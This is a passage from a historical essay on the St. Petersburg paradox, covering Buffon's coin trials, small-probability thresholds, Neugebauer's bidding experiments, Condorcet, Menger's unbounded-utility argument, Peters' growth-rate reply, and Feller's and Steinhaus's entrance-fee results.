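Luck also affected the result. On average, four games in 2,048 should last ten tosses or more, and the chance of seeing none is about 2 percent. A single game ending on the twelfth toss would have paid 2,048 écus and raised the average by one écu. Neugebauer cites fourteen later repetitions, some by hand and some by computer, which averaged 7.3 coins per game. In another thousand simulated repetitions the mean was 9.8 and the median 6.8, so a few very long games pull the mean up.

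Buffon nevertheless used the figure of 5 to measure the worth of money. He supposed that doubling a sum always multiplies its worth by the same factor, and found that this factor must be only 9/5 for the game to have a total worth of 5. This scale has every weakness of the trial. Unlike Cramer, Buffon also forgot to convert the game's worth back into a price, which would have been about 6.7 coins.

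### One outcome or ten thousand

Any small-probability threshold has a more basic fault. The rule applies to single outcomes, but people can divide the same game into outcomes in different ways. A game that ends on the thirteenth toss has a probability of 1/8,192, so it counts under Buffon's first limit. Now suppose that one extra toss decides whether the bank pays the 4,096 coins from its left or right drawer. Each of these two outcomes has a probability of 1/16,384, so the rule excludes both, and the price falls from 6½ coins to 6 although the player receives the same money. If the bank picks at random from 10,000 drawers after every game, all outcomes fall below the limit and the game is worth nothing under the rule.

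Combining outcomes has the opposite effect. Buffon ignores all games longer than thirteen tosses, yet their total probability is 1/8,192, the same as that of a game of exactly thirteen tosses, which he counts.

One could repair the rule by first combining all outcomes that pay the same amount. This deals with the drawers, but the rule fails again if each drawer holds a slightly different sum. A better repair is to ignore the largest prizes only as long as their *combined* probability stays below the limit, since relabeling does not change that total. With a limit of 1/10,000, this version keeps fourteen tosses and values the game at 7 coins. Nicolaus came close to it in 1728, when he added up the probabilities of all prizes of 32 coins or more.

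Even the repaired rule has trouble when a small risk is repeated. A man of 56 who ignores each day's risk of death ignores a risk of about 3.5 percent over the year, which matters to a life insurer. Buffon himself relied on small chances adding up. To cure a man of buying a daily ticket in a lottery with 10,000 blanks and one prize, he offered to bet at even odds that the man would die before winning.

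### Bids in Hannover and Granada

People may in fact ignore small chances, whether or not they should. Neugebauer tested this with shortened versions of the game that have a maximum prize. If people ignore the rarest prizes, raising the maximum beyond a certain point should not raise what they will pay.

In the first experiment, economics students in Hannover bid their own money for the right to play. The highest bidder won but paid only the second-highest bid, so nobody had a reason to bid less than they thought the game was worth. The winner then played for real by drawing table-tennis balls from a bag. The median bid was €1.50 when the maximum prize was €250, €2.01 when it was €1,000, €2.00 when it was €10,000, and €1.85 when there was no maximum. The differences were not statistically significant.

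To find where the prices stop rising, Neugebauer and two student researchers then asked 361 people in and around the university's student restaurant what was the most they would pay.

| Maximum prize in euros | Expectation in euros | Median price in euros | People asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.63 | 1.00 | 50 |
| 16 | 3.00 | 2.00 | 50 |
| 32 | 3.50 | 3.00 | 51 |
| 50 | 3.78 | 3.00 | 50 |
| 100 | 4.28 | 3.00 | 85 |
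| 1,000 | 5.98 | 3.00 | 75 |

The median rises until the maximum reaches €32 and then stays the same. However, respondents did not have to pay the amounts they named. When the researchers offered the game for €5, only 19 of the 99 people who had named at least that much bought it. A third experiment, with 232 students in Granada, therefore returned to real-money auctions. The median bid was €1.10 for a maximum of €16, and between €1.50 and €2.00 for maximums from €32 to €1,024.

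Neugebauer concludes that people ignore probabilities smaller than 1/32, much as Nicolaus had guessed. The data fit this conclusion, but they also fit Cramer's square root rule reasonably well. Under Cramer's rule, a game with a maximum of €32 is worth €2.50 and one with a maximum of €1,000 is worth €2.84. Bids that vary by a euro or two from person to person can easily hide a difference of 34 cents. Neugebauer calculates at most a 1.4 percent chance that all the tests missed a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation, which he calls small. But Cramer's rule predicts an even smaller difference for most pairs of maximums. The experiments are strong evidence that people don't price games by expectation, but much weaker evidence that they treat small probabilities as zero.

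### The long run and the single play

Condorcet kept the accepted probabilities and the expectation, and asked when an average is a suitable price. An average can stand in for an unknown true value, as when an astronomer averages several measurements of the time of noon. But the average of a gamble may be a result that cannot occur. Someone with 99 chances in 100 of winning 1 coin and one chance of losing 99 has an expectation of zero, but will certainly either win 1 coin or lose 99.

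Condorcet justified the expectation by repetition. If players use it as the stake over a very large number of games, each player's chances of ending ahead or behind approach equality. Any other stake would make one side almost certain to lose in the end. He therefore separated two questions that Nicolaus had treated as one. When players break off a game, they should divide the money by expectation, because they cannot do better and the rule is fair over many such divisions. Before a game begins, they must first decide whether fairness that appears only after many games is a good enough reason to play.

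A player who pays the expectation to enter the St. Petersburg game will usually lose money. Suppose the game stops after 2,048 tosses and pays nothing if heads has not come up by then. The expectation is 1,024 coins, but a player who pays this much gets the stake back only if the game reaches the eleventh toss, which happens on average once in 1,024 games. Allowing more tosses raises the price and makes a profit even less likely.

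Condorcet also considered the bank's side of the game. With a limit of 36 tosses and payments in deniers, the smallest French coin, the bank receives 18 deniers and may have to pay 2^35 deniers, or about 143 million livres. (His text gives a tenth of this.) No sane person would risk a fortune for 18 deniers. Both sides could sensibly accept the price if they played often enough, but the longest games, which pay the largest prize, occur about once in 69 billion games.

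Condorcet had a similar reply to Daniel Bernoulli. He accepted that money is worth more to a poorer person, Jallais and colleagues report, but saw no reason to choose the logarithm over any other rule with the same property. In a memoir of 1784 he also denied that a sensible merchant reduces a risky venture to a single number. Such a merchant wants a fairly high probability of recovering the investment with interest and a return for the work. He also wants a very high probability of not losing more than a given amount, and near certainty of keeping enough to feed his family.

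Unlike Buffon's, these thresholds apply to the total probability of losing more than some amount, a probability that stays the same however finely anyone divides the outcomes. They also fit Condorcet's advice on repeated play in the *Élémens*, that players should lower their stakes after each loss in proportion to the money they have left. This advice leads back toward the rule he had called arbitrary. Neugebauer notes that a nineteenth-century version of proportional staking yields Daniel's logarithm, because such bets repeatedly multiply a fortune, and the average logarithm of the multipliers determines how fast it grows.

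Condorcet proposed to find the numbers by studying people "who are known to be wise and whose projects succeeded", such as by working out what probability of avoiding a loss the profitable insurance offices had secured. This was a better plan than Daniel's appeal to the instincts of merchants, because it called for real accounts, but Condorcet never collected any. In 1785 he wrote that the limit could not have a fixed value and must depend on the subject and on the harm an error would do. Two years later he looked for a risk so slight that people accept it willingly, and suggested the chance of drowning on the ferry from Calais to Dover. He had no figures for the crossing, so he proposed to work from mortality tables instead, but he never arrived at a definite rule.

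## From Laplace to Menger and Feller, 1812–1937

Pierre-Simon Laplace accepted Daniel Bernoulli's solution, including the logarithm that Condorcet had called arbitrary, and gave moral expectation a chapter in his *Théorie analytique des probabilités* of 1812. Peters (2011) points out in *Menger 1934 revisited* that Laplace calculated from the buyer's side, subtracting the price from every possible final fortune before averaging the logarithms. Daniel had already given the same equation for a buyer of the St. Petersburg game, though Peters treats it as Laplace's silent correction of him. Under the logarithmic rule, a player with 100 coins should pay at most 4.36 coins for the right to play, and should not sell that right for less than 4.39. Laplace also limited the number of tosses and paid the player nothing if none came up heads.

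### A bank with a billion coins

Siméon-Denis Poisson focused on the other player's ability to pay rather than the worth of money. In his 1837 treatise on the probability of judgments, he argued that nobody can promise to pay more than they own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces similar objections back to Buffon and Alexis Fontaine in the eighteenth century, and Daniel Bernoulli had considered one before he turned to utility.

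If the bank owns 2^*k* coins and hands them all over when the prize is larger, the arithmetic is the same as for Cramer's ceiling on the worth of money. The first *k* tosses add half a coin each and all longer games together add one coin, so the game is worth *k*/2 + 1 coins. With 2^30 coins in the bank, a little over a billion, the game is worth 16 coins. The bank would need about 275 billion coins for the game to be worth 20.

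This makes the expectation finite, but 16 coins is still far more than most people will pay. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey revived Poisson's objection in 1983 and called anyone who offers the game a liar. According to the encyclopedia, Alan Hájek and Michael Smithson replied that a player who gives the bank's promise even one chance in a million of being good still has an infinite expectation, since a millionth of infinity is infinite. A central bank could also print whatever it owed, but Jeffrey answered that the resulting inflation would make the largest prizes worth much less. That may well be true, but it is an argument about the worth of money, so it returns to Cramer and Daniel's approach.

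A limit on the player's funds matters too. A gambler who bets on heads and doubles the stake after every loss has staked 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^(*n*−1) = 2^*n* − 1 coins by the time heads comes on toss *n*, and then collects 2^*n*, ending one coin ahead whatever *n* is. Bru, Bru and Chung (2009), in *Borel and the St. Petersburg Martingale*, report that the French mathematician Émile Borel came to see the St. Petersburg paradox as a minor case of this older puzzle, in which a betting system seems to turn a fair game into a certain profit. Martin-Löf (2001), in *An analysis of two modifications of the Petersburg game*, shows that the profit disappears when money can run out. A gambler who can afford only ten stakes wins 1 coin with probability 1,023/1,024 and loses 1,023 coins otherwise, so the expected gain is zero.

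### Prizes that outrun the logarithm

Karl Menger, a Viennese mathematician and the son of the economist Carl Menger, asked whether Daniel's approach would still work if the prizes changed. In *The role of uncertainty in economics*, Menger (1979) says he had essentially finished the paper by 1923 and presented it to the Viennese Economic Society in 1927. According to *Ethics and economics in Karl Menger*, the editor of the Viennese economics journal refused the paper because it contained too many formulas, and it appeared only in 1934, after Oskar Morgenstern had taken over as editor.

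The argument is short. Suppose that a person's utility function *u* has no ceiling. Then for every toss *n* there is some sum of money *D*(*n*) whose utility is at least 2^*n*, because otherwise 2^*n* would itself be a ceiling. Offer *D*(*n*) as the prize when heads first comes on toss *n*. The moral expectation is then at least

(1/2) × 2 + (1/4) × 4 + (1/8) × 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …,

which is infinite. The original paradox has returned, with utility in place of coins.

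How fast the prizes must grow to make the sum diverge depends on the function. With Cramer's square root, prizes of 4, 16, 64 and so on are enough, since their roots are 2, 4 and 8. The logarithm flattens large sums much more. Under it, the utilities of the original doubling prizes rise by the same small step with each toss, which is why Daniel's sum converges. To make that sum diverge, each prize must be the square of the one before, as in the series e^(2^*n*), where e is about 2.718. The table takes the natural logarithm of each prize as its utility.

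| First heads on toss | Probability | Prize in coins | Utility of the prize | Added to the moral expectation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 7.39 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 54.6 | 4 | 1 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 2,981 | 8 | 1 |
| 4 | 1/16 | 8.9 million | 16 | 1 |
| 5 | 1/32 | 79 trillion | 32 | 1 |

A player's existing fortune does not remove the paradox, because it only raises the logarithm of each final sum. Menger's version scales the prizes to the player's fortune *W*. It pays *W*e^(2^*n*) − *W*, so the player ends with *W*e^(2^*n*) and gains 2^*n* in utility.

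A bounded utility function avoids the problem, because if no sum of money has a utility above some number *M*, no average of such utilities can exceed *M*, whatever the prizes. Menger concluded that utility must be bounded, a condition that Cramer's first proposal meets but his second and Daniel Bernoulli's do not. The same construction defeats d'Alembert's gradual discount on long runs, because as long as every run keeps some positive probability, one can raise its prize until the product of the two is at least 1.

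Poisson's limit does give Menger's game a finite value. If the bank owns 79 trillion coins, the first five tosses add 1 each to the moral expectation and all the later ones together add 1 more. To a player who owns nothing, the game is then worth e^6, or about 403 coins. In *Evaluating gambles using dynamics* (2014), Peters and the physicist Murray Gell-Mann make this general point against Menger, that a utility function needs no upper bound if wealth has one. This is a reasonable defense of the logarithm for practical use. But it makes a person's valuation depend on how much money exists, and Menger asked what the rule implies when the prizes are as described.

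### What people will stake

Menger did not think a ceiling on utility explained everything about gambling. According to *Ethics and economics in Karl Menger*, he cited games that offer a single very large prize with a very small probability, and others that offer a moderate prize with a very high probability. People depart from the expectation in both, although neither involves an infinite series. He explained this by proposing that most people underrate very small and very high probabilities and overrate those in between. The claim about very small probabilities agrees with Nicolaus Bernoulli's guess, but it is hard to reconcile with the popularity of lottery tickets, which people buy for more than their expectation.

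Menger also thought that total wealth was the wrong measure of what a person can afford to risk. He distinguished the amount people need to maintain their present standard of living from the smaller amount they need to stay alive. In his view, a person's attitude to risk depends mainly on the wealth left over after the first. Two people with 10,000 coins each may therefore behave differently if one needs 9,000 to live as before and the other needs 2,000, although Daniel's logarithm implies that they should pay the same price for any gamble. In a passage that Peters quotes, Menger held that a normal person "will risk only a limited part of his total wealth" on games of chance.

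### Buying the chance and selling it

The economist Paul Samuelson wrote in 1977 that Menger's paper "stands above all criticism". Peters disagrees, and he has a reason to defend the logarithm: in *The time resolution of the St. Petersburg paradox* (2010), he derived it without relying on the pleasure money gives. An expectation averages over many imaginary copies of a player, whereas a real player has one fortune that changes over time. If each gamble multiplies that fortune, as when people reinvest their winnings, maximizing its long-run growth is the same as maximizing Daniel's moral expectation, as it was for proportional staking. Menger's ban on unbounded functions would therefore rule out both methods.

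One of Peters's two objections concerns Menger's choice of prizes. Menger thought it obvious that no normal person would risk a whole fortune on his modified game, but its smallest prize is *W*(e^2 − 1), about 6.4 times the player's fortune. Someone who pays all of their 100 coins receives at least 639 back, so they risk nothing. Peters is right that the example fails to support Menger's remark, but it can easily be repaired by fixing the prizes at e^(2^*n*) coins for everyone, as Peters does.

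Peters's main objection is that Menger added up the utility of the prizes but left out the price of entry. Under logarithmic utility, a player who spends their last coin loses infinite utility, and Peters sets this loss against the infinite gain. If the game stops after a fixed number of tosses and then returns the stake, gain and loss always cancel at some price below the player's fortune. Allowing more tosses pushes that price closer to the whole fortune but never beyond it. Peters concludes that nobody should pay everything they own, so the price is finite and this resolves the paradox.

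The rule behind this calculation counts the loss at the moment of purchase separately from the later gain. Peters takes it from a general passage in Daniel's paper. It is stricter than Daniel's equation for a buyer of the game. For the original prizes and a fortune of 10 ducats, the highest price it allows is about 2.3 ducats instead of 2.9.

Even under the stricter rule, the finite price is hardly sensible. Suppose the prizes are e^(2^*n*) coins and the buyer owns a million. Paying 999,999 coins lowers the buyer's utility by 13.8, the natural logarithm of a million, while the prizes bring an infinite expected gain in utility. The buyer should therefore accept. But in seven games out of eight, the buyer will end with fewer than 3,000 coins. Menger considered accepting such a gamble absurd, and the price of entry does not prevent it.

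Peters partly concedes the point. His growth rule goes further than the stricter one by recommending purchase at any price that leaves the player with something, however little, after the smallest prize. He says that real people would be unwise to follow it literally here, because it assumes they can play such games repeatedly. Faced with a single offer, he writes, mathematics "must shrug its shoulders and admit defeat". This is a fair description of the limits of a growth rate, but the problem of 1713 was about a single offer.

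The objection fails completely for someone who already holds the chance and is thinking of selling it. Such a person pays nothing to enter, so there is no loss of utility to set against the infinite gain. Any finite offer has a finite utility, so the holder must refuse it. The holder should decline even a trillion coins for the same game, although fifteen games in sixteen pay less than nine million. The finance scholar Jayanth Varma reached the same conclusion in *Time Resolution of the St. Petersburg Paradox* (2013), which reinstates Menger's proof by comparing the game with an arbitrarily large sure payment. On his blog, Varma accepts Peters's point that a buyer with logarithmic utility would pay only a finite price, but asks instead what sure reward a person would give up to play. Nearly all of Daniel's own figures for the game are answers to this second kind of question.

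### A price for a thousand games

While Menger changed the prizes, others returned to repeated play. Buffon had noticed that the average payout rises with the number of games. According to the website Arcane Knowledge, Sydney Lupton extended Buffon's reasoning in 1889 to any number of games *N*, for which the average should be about half the base-2 logarithm of *N*. The calculation still relied on typical counts and did not estimate how far the actual average might differ by chance.

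Khinchin proved the first theorems in 1925. He supposed that players think about their average winnings over many games, and asked what that average would be. Salov translates his two results. If "average" means the geometric mean, the *N*th root of the product of *N* payouts, it settles at 2 coins. This is also Daniel's price for a player who owns nothing, since both come from averaging logarithms. The ordinary average never settles. Khinchin proved that, with a probability as close to 1 as one likes, it eventually stays between (log *N*)^(1−δ) and (log *N*)^(1+δ), where δ is any small positive number. The result gives the order of growth but is too coarse to set a price, because for large *N* the bounds allow both log *N* and ten times log *N*. Salov notes that neither Menger nor Samuelson mentions the result.

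The Croatian-born mathematician William Feller found the missing factor. He used prizes of 2, 4, 8 and so on, twice the usual ones, so that each toss adds a whole coin to the expectation. Let *S* be the total winnings from *N* games. Csörgő and Simons (1993), in *On Steinhaus' Resolution of the St. Petersburg Paradox*, state his theorem as

*S* / (*N* log₂ *N*) → 1 in probability.

This means that for any margin, however small, the chance that the ratio differs from 1 by more than that margin approaches zero as *N* grows.

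To see why, let *L* be log₂ *N* and ignore every prize above *NL*. One game pays such a prize with probability below 2/(*NL*), so the chance that any of the *N* games does is below 2/*L*. There are about *L* + log₂ *L* possible smaller prizes, and each adds one coin to the expected value of a game, so the expected total over *N* games is about *N*(*L* + log₂ *L*). The standard deviation of that total, which measures its typical distance from the expected value, is at most *N*√(2*L*). As *L* grows, log₂ *L* and √(2*L*) both become small compared with *L*, which leaves *NL* as the main term.

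For 1,024 games, *L* is 10, so Feller's price is 10 coins per game, or 10,240 in total. With the usual prizes, the price is 5 coins per game. Buffon's 2,048 games paid an average of 4.9 coins, while the formula gives 5.5. For about a million games, *L* is 20, so the price per game is double that for 1,024 games. A price can therefore be fair in Feller's sense only for a stated number of games. For a single game the formula gives zero, because the logarithm of 1 is zero.

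The theorem is also weaker than it may seem. At *N* = 1,024, the neglected term log₂ *L* is 3.3, a third of *L*, and there is about a 12 percent chance that at least one of the games will pay 16,384 coins or more, which would add at least 16 coins to the average per game. Martin-Löf showed in 1985 that as *N* increases through powers of 2, the average winnings minus log₂ *N* approach a fixed distribution. The uncertainty in coins therefore stays about the same and shrinks only relative to the price, which keeps rising. Csörgő and Simons add that Chow and Robbins proved that the convergence does not hold with probability 1, because in an endless series of games very large prizes keep disturbing the ratio of average winnings to log₂ *N*.

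Fairness in this sense also does not protect a player from steady losses. In 1945 Feller described a different game in which the expected loss is zero but the player is almost certain to be behind after many plays. The loss becomes small compared with the total fees, though it may still matter to the player.

The Polish mathematician Hugo Steinhaus proposed another set of fees in 1949. Write a 2 in every second place of an endless list, a 4 in every second gap that remains, then an 8, and so on:

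2, 4, 2, 8, 2, 4, 2, 16, …

The player pays the next number on the list before each game. Half the fees are 2, a quarter are 4 and an eighth are 8, the same proportions as the prizes in the long run. The fees for 1,024 games total 12,288 coins, somewhat more than Feller's price. Steinhaus thought that a person who would not pay 20 coins for every game might happily accept this scheme, since large fees would be as rare as large prizes. He offered no evidence for this, and the player must pay 1,024 coins for the 512th game, with an even chance of getting back only 2.

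Feller's work is also the most likely explanation for the end date in Jorland's title, which Menger's 1934 paper does not account for. In 1937 Feller published "Über das Gesetz der grossen Zahlen", a paper on the law of large numbers that gave general conditions under which totals stabilize even without a finite expectation. The inference about Jorland's end date rests only on this paper's year and subject. Rogers (1957), in *A note on the law of large numbers*, cites the paper beside Kolmogorov's work on the same subject. Feller's 1945 note then dealt with entrance fees for the St. Petersburg game, and he later wrote in his textbook that "the modern student will hardly understand the mysterious discussions" of the paradox.

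### Bounded and unbounded utility today

Decision theorists still discuss the paradox, mostly in Menger's form, with prizes measured directly in utility. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they agree that the declining value of extra money is too narrow a solution, but not on whether utility must have a ceiling. Kenneth Arrow held that it must, a view usually supported by the continuity axiom. If a person ranks B between A and C, the axiom requires some mixture of A and C that is as good as B. If C is a gamble of infinite utility, no such mixture exists, because even the smallest chance of C outweighs B. But the axiom forces a ceiling only if it applies to gambles with infinitely many prizes, and a person offered the St. Petersburg game may see that as a reason to reject the axiom. Robert Aumann pointed out that the prizes need not be money or goods and could be experiences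 such as entering a monastery or climbing a mountain, for which a ceiling is less obvious. If utility does have a ceiling, ruin has a utility of 0, and a person's present life already has 99 percent of the maximum, that person must refuse every gamble with more than a 1 percent chance of ruin, however good the prize. Jeffrey Russell and Yoaav Isaacs argue in a 2021 paper that without a ceiling, the game is worth more than any prize it can give, and no bid for it is the right one.
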